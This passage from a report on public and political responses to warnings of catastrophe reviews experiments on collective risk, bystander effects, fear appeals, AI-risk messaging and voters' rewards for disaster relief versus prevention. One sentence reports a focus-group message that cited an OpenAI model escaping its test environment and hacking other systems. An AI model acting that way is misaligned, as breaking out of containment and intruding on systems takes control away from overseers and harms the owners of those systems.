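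Rich players can do more harm to the group if they are able to protect themselves separately. In *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, Malthouse (2026) gave people a choice between a private solution and a public one that would cover the whole group. Richer players favoured the private solution and put a smaller share of their endowment into the public one, whether their wealth came from luck or merit. Poorer players often ended up with no protection, and inequality grew in every country. Groups were more likely to get the public solution if some members contributed early and others then matched them.

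Communication can help rich and poor players cooperate. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a computer forced three poor players to pay the maximum for three rounds while three rich players paid nothing. When the players then made their own choices without communicating, the groups kept the same unfair pattern. When players could make non-binding pledges in the fourth and seventh rounds, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, the poor believed them, and many more groups avoided disaster.

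*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar benefit from letting players share how they felt and how they thought the game would go. The benefit came from players already inclined to help, who kept contributing even when the group had fallen far behind, whereas without communication they tended to give up. Communication did not change the behavior of committed free riders. If that holds outside the laboratory, a warning may do more good by keeping people who are already willing to help from losing hope than by frightening those who are not.

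### From the laboratory to a government

Players in these games had no reason to doubt the danger, because the experimenter had stated it as a rule. People can dispute a real warning, and much of the argument over technological dangers is about whether they are real. The games therefore test how groups respond to a danger they believe in, but can't show how groups decide what to believe. Players also couldn't pay for a study to find out more.

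The Australian players also took home only about $20 on average, and they were risking money the experimenters had just given them. Most were students who didn't know each other and would probably never meet again. Governments deal with each other for decades and can retaliate over trade or borders, which should make cooperation easier. But ministers, unlike the players, spend other people's money and answer to voters and industries that lose from cooperation.

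The experiments also cover short periods. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* describes two of the longer ones, run in Spain in 2018 and 2020, in which groups played one round a day for 28 days. Researchers concluded from the first that shared risk changes social norms and promotes cooperation. The second took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, so it could show whether living through a real shared danger had the same effect, and mostly it didn't. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, classes the outcome as mixed because contributions and success rates stayed about the same.

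Even 28 days is much shorter than the 30 years a danger might take to arrive. Protection might become cheaper over those years, and Hanson's case for waiting depends partly on that possibility. *When delaying action becomes attractive* (2026), a trial registered in July 2026 that runs until June 2027, will test whether groups succeed more or less often when the cost of contributing falls over time.

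### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested how students would respond to an unannounced danger by piping what looked like smoke into a room where they were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. If students in groups of three had been as likely to report it, at least one would have done so in over 98% of groups, but someone did in only three of the eight groups. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it.

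Free riding explains little of this. Reporting the smoke took only a short walk, and each student could see that nobody else had gone. Latané and Darley thought people saw the calm of those around them as a sign that the smoke was harmless. Each student was also trying to look calm, so they could all mislead one another even if none of them felt confident.

Eliezer Yudkowsky based a well-known argument about AI on this study in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can.) He thinks people stay in the smoke mainly because they are afraid of looking panicky. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under the door, but it makes it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, so people can leave without embarrassment. Yudkowsky argues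 that no event will do this for AGI, so people who say they will act once the danger is clear are waiting for a signal that will never come. He thinks they should act on the evidence they already have.

This claim is stronger than saying that societies need a lot of evidence before they fund risk reduction. If he is right, more evidence won't get a society to fund it, because people hold each other back.

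Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agrees that embarrassment makes groups too cautious about showing concern, but she doubts that alarms are how people usually overcome it, partly because real fire alarms often fail to get people to act. In a filmed rerun of the smoke study in which an alarm also rang, the person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while the people sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace also mentions the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some diners had reportedly been unwilling to leave before finishing their meals or paying the bill.

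This evidence is weaker than the original study. The actors in the film had instructions to stay put, and several of Grace's other examples are Twitter posts by people ignoring alarms that may well have been drills. Still, the evidence does show that common knowledge of an alarm isn't always enough to make people respond.

She argues more broadly that concern usually builds gradually. As evidence accumulates, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, and each makes it easier for the next. She thinks people came to worry about the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear weapons this way, without any single moment when worry became respectable. The process is slower than it should be, and she isn't confident it will be fast enough for AI, but it does let people act. An alarm can still help more modestly by giving cautious people something to cite besides their own judgment.

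One commenter on Grace's post replied that the rarity of natural fire alarms is exactly the problem, and cited the early response to Covid-19 as an example of how badly people coordinate without one. The smoke study fits either view. Most groups did nothing, as Yudkowsky would expect, but in three of the eight someone reported the smoke without an alarm. If Yudkowsky is right, someone has to build an alarm or persuade people to act without one. On Grace's account, anything that makes early warners less afraid of ridicule should mean that a slightly weaker warning is enough to make people act.

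### The price of being first

Caviola and colleagues measured that fear in the first of the *Crying wolf* studies. They asked 397 Americans to imagine being experts on biological risks who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. Participants could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Millions would die if the virus came and there was no vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never came.

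Half the participants read that their names would be public if they gave the warning, and half that they would stay anonymous. All were assured that decision makers would take the warning seriously. Being named made people less willing to warn, though they still leaned slightly towards doing so. Their average willingness was 4.56 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.25 for the anonymous group. The difference in worry about blame was larger, at 4.12 for the named group and 2.90 for the anonymous group.

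A second study compared a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people to one with a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected deaths were almost the same. Participants feared more blame for warning about the unlikely storm, and were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. Because the unlikely storm was also deadlier, the study can't fully separate the effects of probability and severity, but severity alone would be an odd reason to fear blame.

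The same pattern appeared among 498 elected local officials in the United States, who considered a possible loss of revenue, and among 500 AI researchers. The researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely catastrophe than for warning of a likely but smaller harm.

These are answers to imagined situations, and the differences are moderate, but they suggest that the caution NASA showed after its Arctic ozone warning may be common.

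The fear of being blamed for a false alarm is realistic. Participants considered a warning less justified when the harm did not occur, even though the warner had the same information in both cases. Judges and lawyers made the same mistake.

Some of the studies suggest ways to reduce the blame on people who give warnings. People were much more willing to warn if others had already done so, and in a simulation this let a few bold warners set off a cascade, much as in Granovetter's crowd. Objective evidence also helped. When the predicted harm didn't occur, people trusted the warner more and blamed her less if she had said at the start how unlikely it was.

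## Experiments on how people respond to alarming messages

Researchers have measured whether stronger wording leads more people to believe in a danger, support a policy against it, or give up their own money or effort. A message that does well on one of these measures often does badly on another.

### Frightening people about their health

A fear appeal is a message that stresses the harm people will suffer if they ignore its advice, such as an anti-smoking poster with a picture of a diseased lung. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This means the average person who saw one ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61% of the comparison group, who saw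 a milder message or none. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, although some health campaigners believe they do.

The effect was about twice as large (0.43 against 0.21) when the message also assured people that they could do what it recommended or that doing it would work. Similarly, in the coordination models, a state that doubts its payment will make a difference has little reason to pay, however bad the disaster would be.

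If people responded only to extreme warnings, very frightening messages should have done much better than moderately frightening ones. Only studies with at least three levels of fear can test this properly, and there were 21 such samples. In these, the very frightening messages did no better. The difference was −0.05, with a margin of error from −0.34 to 0.24, which is too wide to rule out a useful gain from extra fear. One sample of 59 people had a very large negative effect, but without it the simple average of the other 20 is still close to zero, at about 0.06.

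Which aspect of the danger a message stressed may have made more difference. Messages that stressed only how bad the harm would be had an average effect of 0.23, compared with 0.43 for those that stressed only the reader's own risk. The second figure comes from just 20 samples, so the gap could be due to chance. Stressing severity alone improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behavior, while stressing both severity and personal risk did change behavior.

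Other researchers are more doubtful that alarming messages change behavior. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only experiments that varied both the threat and the effectiveness of the response, and that measured what people did afterwards. Only six studies qualified. In these, a greater threat changed behavior only when people had an effective way to respond. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of its studies recorded whether people got vaccinated, and in that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to vaccination.

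Most of this research is also about people protecting themselves. At least 202 of Tannenbaum's 248 samples concerned health, where a person who takes the advice gets most of the benefit. Only 13 concerned the environment or society, with an average effect of 0.24. People who warn about a shared danger usually ask for spending that protects everyone, so free riding could weaken the warning's effect even if it frightens people.

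### A doom message in 63 countries

Climate change is closer to the kind of risk this report covers. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short exercises and messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" account of the consequences of climate change. The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

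Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do a dull task to have real trees planted, one for each page they completed, up to eight. Each page had 60 numbers, and they had to find those with an even first digit and an odd second digit.

| Outcome | Best result among the 11 | Doom message |
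|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Up 2.3 points, from making climate change feel closer | No more than 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policy (0 to 100) | Up 2.6 points, from writing a letter to a future adult | No more than 2.6 points, with a fall among people who doubted climate change |
| Willingness to share a climate fact | Up 12.1%, from the doom message | Up 12.1% |
| Trees planted | No improvement | Apparently fewer trees |

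The doom message was the best at getting people to pass on information, but it was also one of several that seemed to make them do less themselves. This could explain how alarming warnings become so prominent without raising much money. People who want attention for a danger would learn that alarming messages spread, even if those messages added little to support for policy.

The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so people who had already spent several minutes on one may have had less patience for searching through numbers. Some of the negative effects remained after Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time. They also suggest that dwelling on the consequences may have made planting a tree seem futile, which would fit the finding that fear appeals work better when they offer an effective response. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

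The doom message seemed to lower policy support among people whose initial belief in climate change, which the researchers estimated from other answers, was below about 65 out of 100. These people were a minority, since average belief was 85.7, but a campaign short of votes would have to win some of them over.

The experiment compares a doom message with no climate message, so it can't show whether a calmer message would have worked as well. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) makes a stricter comparison, in which 1,654 participants read either a factual climate report or a letter from an imagined person living in the future, in some cases their own child. Those who read a letter were no more supportive of climate policy, and no more willing to donate to a reforestation charity, than those who read the report.

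### Warnings about AI

Experiments on warnings about AI have mostly compared extinction warnings with other warnings. Critics often complain that extinction warnings distract from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

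The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. People thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they read.

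This is good evidence against distraction among individual readers, but much weaker evidence about budgets. A ministry has a limited number of officials, so it could neglect one danger even if they worried equally about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the open questions. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policies and signing a petition, but their article focuses on beliefs.

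In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report a test of which messages about AI might move people to act. Among the 1,063 participants, jobs and children were the most promising themes, and existential risk was the weakest in every demographic group. The researchers are campaigners who want the public to demand AI regulation, so they have no obvious reason to play down the danger. But the test compared subjects, not degrees of alarm. A message about a child's safety may do better because the child is familiar and the harm is near, and a milder version of the extinction message might have done even worse.

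Fear-appeal research gives little support to the theory that extinction messages fail partly because people defend themselves against reminders of death. The messages shown to 89 of Tannenbaum's samples included the word "death", and none of the three predictions the team drew from this theory held up. But those messages were about dangers such as drunk driving, and people may react differently to the prospect of everyone dying.

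Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several prominent extinction warnings, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to AI. If the reports caused the rise, people were responding to harm that had already happened (a "warning shot") rather than to a stronger warning.

A campaign can combine these themes. The consultancy Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most persuasive case for safety rules began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and then to future catastrophes. Focus groups are small and this was not a controlled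 experiment, so the result suggests a message without measuring its effect.

Longer arguments can change minds a little. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander assigned more than 3,000 of his readers to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth dates. Four of the essays argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth was about whether we live in a simulation. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that concern rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and that about two thirds of the increase remained a month later. The four essays differed considerably in style and length, but not significantly in their effect. One reader objected that people might have been polite to a blogger they liked. Only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey returned for the second.

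Some people at a public event at Harvard in March 2026 also became more worried. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and debate about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while no self-described expert raised theirs and 20% lowered it. Soares co-wrote the book, there was no control group, and people who attend such an event are not typical. The second survey also came straight after the event, and Alexander's readers were most worried straight after reading. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that experts became only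 slightly more concerned after reading AI safety texts, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would best test the claim about extreme warnings. Researchers would give people the same account of an AI danger, but set the chance of disaster at 1%, 10% or 50% and vary the number of deaths separately. Participants would then divide real money between reducing the danger and something else they valued. If spending on the danger rose sharply between two levels, that would suggest a warning has to pass some threshold before people will pay. A steady rise would suggest that moderate warnings lead people to spend moderate amounts on protection, and no rise would suggest that the numbers don't matter much.

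### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Similar experiments on other subjects suggest that the severity of a harm has little effect on how much people will pay to prevent it. In the best-known study, published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

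Psychologists call this insensitivity to scale. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil and offer a sum based on how the picture makes them feel. The number of birds has little effect on the sum because it hardly changes the picture.

Here, multiplying the harm by 100 raised the sum by 10%. If every further hundredfold increase did the same, the danger would have to be about 300 million times as large to raise the sum by 50%. That extrapolation shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows how little severity could affect what people pay. A society that refused to pay much to prevent a thousand deaths might not pay much more to prevent a million, so insensitivity to scale can't by itself explain why extreme warnings would succeed where moderate ones fail. It better explains why societies might spend too little on the very worst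 dangers.

Critics of the bird experiment point out that participants also read that the birds were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, and may reasonably have thought that all three losses were small. Each person saw only one number, with nothing to compare it to. The economist Richard Carson reviewed similar surveys in 1997 and found that willingness to pay rose detectably with scale in most of them, though a detectable increase can still be far less than proportional. Governments can avoid much of the problem by having analysts count lives, as many do when setting road-safety budgets, provided that voters accept the spending the analysts recommend.

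### After a false alarm

The Goodhart argument depends on false alarms making people slower to respond to the next warning. The best data come from tornadoes, because about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties across the United States and estimated that a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people, and injured between 14% and 32% more, where the recent share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

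That is substantial harm, though far from the complete loss of trust in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The evidence is also indirect, because Simmons and Sutter counted casualties rather than people taking shelter. Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that their impressions of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter. People may not do what they say in a survey, but false alarms seem unlikely to erode trust much if people don't notice how many there are.

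In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), volunteers received a forecast and advice each night and decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a much larger penalty if the roads froze. Volunteers trusted the advice less and followed it less often when it produced more false alarms, but a small reduction in false alarms made no significant difference.

People judge a weather service on hundreds of warnings, most of them settled within hours. Warnings about new technologies come from many people, concern different dangers and may take decades to prove right or wrong, so the public has no clear false-alarm rate to react to. One famous failed warning could therefore count for more than it should, or be forgotten before the next warning, and the tornado data don't show which would happen.

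The road-salting experiment suggests that stating the probability is an easy way to protect trust. Volunteers followed the advice more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing. This fits the *Crying wolf* studies' findings on warners who state the odds at the start. A warner who gives a 5% chance of disaster may get less attention than one who says that disaster is coming, but she has less to retract if no disaster occurs.

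## Election and budget records

Experiments can show what persuades the public, but politicians usually decide whether to pay for protection, and they have to think about the next election.

Suppose a mayor can build a flood wall in a town that floods about once every 25 years. Residents pay for the wall immediately through their taxes. The chance of a flood during her four-year term is only about 15%, so she will probably face the voters with a higher tax bill and a wall that has not yet stopped a flood. If a flood does come and the wall holds, the streets stay dry, and few residents can picture how deep the water would have been. If the flood comes ten years later, somebody else may be mayor. If she doesn't build the wall, she keeps taxes down, and she can still be seen handing out aid if the town floods.

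This story predicts that politicians will gain votes from relief but not from prevention.

### Relief and votes in American counties

Healy and Malhotra (*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, 2009) tested the prediction on the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For nearly every county, they added up federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They then compared each county with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between counties, such as a location on the Florida coast. They also adjusted for the national swing, the damage from disasters and the county's previous vote.

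Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. The margin of error allows a gain of at most about 0.12 points from the same increase, which is fairly good evidence that any electoral reward was small.

Voters were ignoring preparedness spending that saved far more than it cost, if Healy and Malhotra's estimates are right. They found that spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved $49.4 million. The extra spending cost $6.7 million, so each extra dollar saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. Flood defences keep reducing damage in later cycles, though they wear out. Assuming 4% interest and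 6% depreciation a year, they put the total value of a dollar of preparedness at about $15.

The $15 figure is often repeated without its uncertainty. The margin of error on the 0.105% alone implies a range of about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. The $15 is also an average for projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably be worth less.

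Healy and Malhotra also tested which part of the mayor's story explained how people voted. If the problem was that voters credited the wrong administration, projects that started and finished within one presidential term should have won votes, but they didn't. Larger projects won no more votes than small ones. Money spent in the year before the election also won no more votes than money spent earlier, so voters weren't short-sighted in the sense of favoring recent spending.

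Who received the money did matter. Healy and Malhotra found that relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but they detected no gain from collective relief, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward, say, a grant for storm shutters. Voters' different responses to relief and preparedness may therefore partly reflect the difference between direct payments and public goods. Healy and Malhotra also had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't test whether voters had never heard about the preparedness projects.

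Counties received about 1.8% more disaster relief for each additional percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party. Healy and Malhotra controlled for previous votes, but if officials also favoured counties that were already shifting towards the president's party, some of the vote gain attributed to relief began before the money arrived.

The pattern is similar in France. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Disasters reduced their chances of winning. Prevention plans significantly reduced the damage to municipal budgets, but voters didn't reward mayors for having one.

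### How long gratitude lasts

In August 2002 the river Elbe caused the worst flood in modern German history, about five weeks before a federal election that many people expected Chancellor Gerhard Schröder to lose. His government sent 45,000 soldiers and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund. Many victims had received money before they voted.

Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011), in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, compared the change in votes in flooded districts with the change elsewhere. They estimate that the government's flood response raised the vote for Schröder's Social Democrats by 7 percentage points in the flooded districts. His coalition won 306 seats in 2002, four more than it needed for a majority. About a quarter of the gain in votes remained at the 2005 election, and none remained by 2009.

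Bechtel and Hainmueller think this is close to the longest that gratitude can last, because the help was enormous, easy to attribute and delivered just before people voted. They present it as a sign that voters remember longer than many scholars had thought. But if voters forget a rescue on this scale within seven years, the mayor can hardly expect thanks for a wall that first holds back a flood after 20 years.

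The threat of punishment for failing to prevent a disaster might make up for the lack of reward for preventing one, but voters seem to punish unevenly. According to *Natural Disasters, ‘Partisan Retrospection,’ and U.S. Presidential Elections* (2022), disasters between 1972 and 2004 reduced the vote for the president's party in counties that were safe for the other party, but not in counties that supported the president's party.

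### Voters who say they want prevention

Healy and Malhotra concluded from how people voted that "voters seem interested only in the cure", but people can't reward a project they don't know about. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, asked Americans directly. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. A second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, gave similar results.

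Gilens and colleagues then described imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, and others had declined to. Increasing prevention spending won 3.3 times as much support as increasing relief spending. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

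People give up nothing by supporting an imaginary governor, so Gilens and colleagues also looked for real votes. They found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Eleven were referendums that legislatures had put to voters at general elections. Voters approved nine of these (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums. This suggests that prevention is about as popular as other causes that legislatures put on the ballot, but it doesn't show that prevention is more popular, because one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. Some of the votes also followed a disaster.

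The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Survey respondents learned what the governor had done, and the survey defined prevention as spending "ahead to prevent a future disaster", which makes it easy to assume that the spending works. Real voters often don't know that the money was spent or whether it did any good.

*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023) reports an experiment with 810 people in a part of Malawi that floods almost every year. Each chose six times between two imaginary candidates for parliament who had handled a flood differently. Candidates who had worked hard on relief gained more support than those who had worked hard on a preparedness plan. But candidates whose plan had limited the damage gained about as much support as those who had donated relief money to the village. Hartmann concludes that voters value effective preparedness as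 much as effective relief, but think preparedness efforts are less likely to succeed.

He also describes a model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which voters have a sensible reason for suspicion. Corrupt politicians can profit from building contracts, and voters can't tell whether a project is needed. Suppose one politician in ten is corrupt and always builds, while the rest build only when the danger is real, which is one time in five. Then 36% of the politicians who build are corrupt, so a voter who sees a new flood wall has reason to be more than three times as suspicious of the politician who built it, even though most who build are honest. The funder who discounts every warning because a few warners exaggerate reasons in a similar way. In Malawi, however, Hartmann found no sign that worries about corruption explained the low reward for preparedness.

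If doubts about effectiveness are the main obstacle, a more alarming warning may not help much. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that people who had lived through disasters, or who thought one was likely to hit their own county, were no more supportive of preparedness spending than others. Patient people were more supportive. In experiments within the survey, telling people how well a measure worked and how little it cost raised support. The findings about risk are correlations, but they count against the idea that voters would pay for protection if they were more worried.

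Brazil is a partial exception to the American and French voting records. Hartmann reports Francisco Cavalcanti's study of droughts there, which found that voters rewarded the president's party for preparedness as well as relief, though relief had a larger and more reliable effect.

Politicians may also misread their voters. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that American state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicise a flood-control project, so voters don't hear about it and don't reward her for it, which seems to confirm her belief. She could break this cycle by publicising the project, without making the danger sound worse.

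### Budgets that stand still and then jump

The explanation so far has been that politicians neglect prevention because it doesn't benefit them politically. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offer an explanation that would apply even if it did. A government can give serious attention to only a few problems at once, and changing a policy means winning over committees, agencies and interest groups that are used to the existing one. Most signals that something is wrong therefore have no effect. Pressure builds until it passes a threshold, and then the issue dominates the agenda and the government makes a large change all at once.

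Suppose, for example, that the evidence about a danger gets one unit better or worse each year, with equal probability. A ministry that followed the evidence exactly would change its budget by one unit every year. A ministry that waited until the evidence was five units away from its current budget, and then caught up in one step, would change its budget by five units once every 25 years on average. With a threshold of ten units, the average wait would be 100 years, because the wait grows with the square of the threshold.

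When the second ministry finally acts, it appears to overreact, because the latest news justified a change of only one unit and the budget moved by five. Baumgartner and Jones think real governments often do overreact, because once an issue is prominent, politicians copy each other and compete to respond.

No one in the example issues an extreme warning. The threshold for action applies to accumulated pressure, which a long series of moderate warnings can build up. This differs from the claim that societies wait for an extreme warning, but outside observers will find the two hard to tell apart because the last warning before action will get the credit.

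The model predicts many tiny budget changes, a few huge ones and not many in between. Jones and Baumgartner found this pattern in the yearly percentage changes in categories of US federal spending since the late 1940s. Compared with a bell curve, the distribution has a taller, thinner peak around zero and longer tails, especially for increases. They and their colleagues later found similar patterns in the budgets of other countries and of local governments.

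However, other processes could produce the same shape. Statisticians measure it with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and 25 for the ministry with a bar of five units. A ministry with no bar could also have a kurtosis of about 25 when the changes in all its programmes are combined. This would happen if each programme's yearly changes followed a bell curve, with typical changes of 2% for nine programmes in ten and 20% for the rest.

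Wars and recessions arrive suddenly, so even a government that responded in exact proportion to events would make a few very large budget changes. Percentage increases also have no upper limit, while no programme can lose more than 100% of its budget.

Some jumps are only bookkeeping. In Healy and Malhotra's data, the government split a general heading called "Disaster Assistance" into several more specific ones in 1997. Anyone following the headings would have recorded the collapse of one programme and the birth of several others. Their totals for preparedness also depend heavily on whether they include grants to fire departments, most of which were a response to the terrorist attacks of September 2001:

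| Three years before the election of | Relief per person | Preparedness per person, without the fire grants | Preparedness per person, with the fire grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $1.22 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $1.75 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $3.55 |

Preparedness spending doubled after 2001 if the grants are included, but fell by two thirds without them. Healy and Malhotra think a shift in priorities towards terrorism explains the fall, which fits the idea that attention to one danger reduces attention to others.

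The best evidence for the attention model comes from comparing stages of government. If friction causes abrupt policy changes, the effect should be mild where action is easy and strong where it is hard. Jones and his colleagues found this in the United States. Congressional hearings, which are easy to hold, changed more smoothly than laws and budgets, which need many people to agree. Sudden events can't easily explain that difference, since the same events lay behind all three. But the finding is about friction in general and doesn't show that governments ignored warnings they should have heeded, because nobody has a measure of what each budget should have been.

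### Disasters as openings

A sudden disaster can raise pressure past the threshold for action in a single day. Thomas Birkland studied how American politics responds to hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls an event a "focusing event" if it is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and if the public and officials learn about it at the same time. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, for example, Congress passed an oil pollution law that had been stalled for years.

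John Kingdon's work on how issues reach the agenda explains why many disasters change little. In his account, awareness of a problem, worked-out proposals, and a political mood that favours action develop more or less separately. A "policy window" opens briefly when all three come together. A disaster can make people aware of a problem overnight, but nobody can design a levee system in the few weeks when ministers are asking for one. For this reason, Nielsen advises developing proposals about AI before a disaster makes them realistic.

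California had a flood-control proposal ready. In January 2005 experts described the flood defences of its Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but little happened. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, after a campaign that cited Katrina, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. In Los Angeles County 67% voted for it, although most of the money would go elsewhere. Katrina, 2,000 miles away, had made the existing warning easy to picture. A stronger warning can't explain the vote, because the Central Valley was no more likely to flood than before.

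Attention faded faster in New Orleans itself. Healy and Malhotra cite a poll from late 2006 in which 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as the top priority. The first poll allowed two answers, but that difference can't account for most of the fall.

This affects long projects most. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's levees. The work was due to finish in 1978, but the date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so it was incomplete when Katrina hit. A law passed in the weeks after a disaster lasts better if it creates a permanent duty or dedicated funding than if it depends on Congress voting for funds every year. Birkland also stresses the role of organised groups. Earthquake engineers and seismologists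 keep asking for safer buildings between earthquakes, but for a long time no comparable group of experts pressed for prevention of hurricane damage.

People can also conclude from a disaster that the government should improve relief rather than prevention. Officials at FEMA, the American emergency agency, told Healy and Malhotra that after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics had focused on the government's failure to help victims. Spending on relief then grew much faster than spending on preparedness.

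Project Impact was an American programme meant to make prevention visible without waiting for a disaster. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those communities between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the damage from that earthquake.

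### Pandemic preparedness

Voters have seen floods, storms and earthquakes, engineers know how to build against them, and past damage is a fair guide to future damage. None of this is true of a new technology, so governments may handle its risks worse than the voting records suggest, or better if novelty attracts attention. The records also don't measure the warnings that came before each disaster. Pandemics are a somewhat closer comparison, because severe ones are rare and before 2020 the case for preparing rested mostly on expert warnings.

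The United States once paid a large sum in response to a severe warning. In November 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza, and Congress provided about $3.8 billion the next month. A strain of bird flu had killed dozens of people in Asia but nobody in the United States, and experts were comparing the danger to the 1918 flu. But Hurricane Katrina had embarrassed the government over its lack of preparation only two months before, so it is unclear whether the warning alone would have been enough.

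By contrast, routine funding through the main federal grant for state and local public health emergencies fell from more than $900 million in 2002 to about $675 million in 2020, before adjusting for inflation. The grant began on a large scale after the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001.

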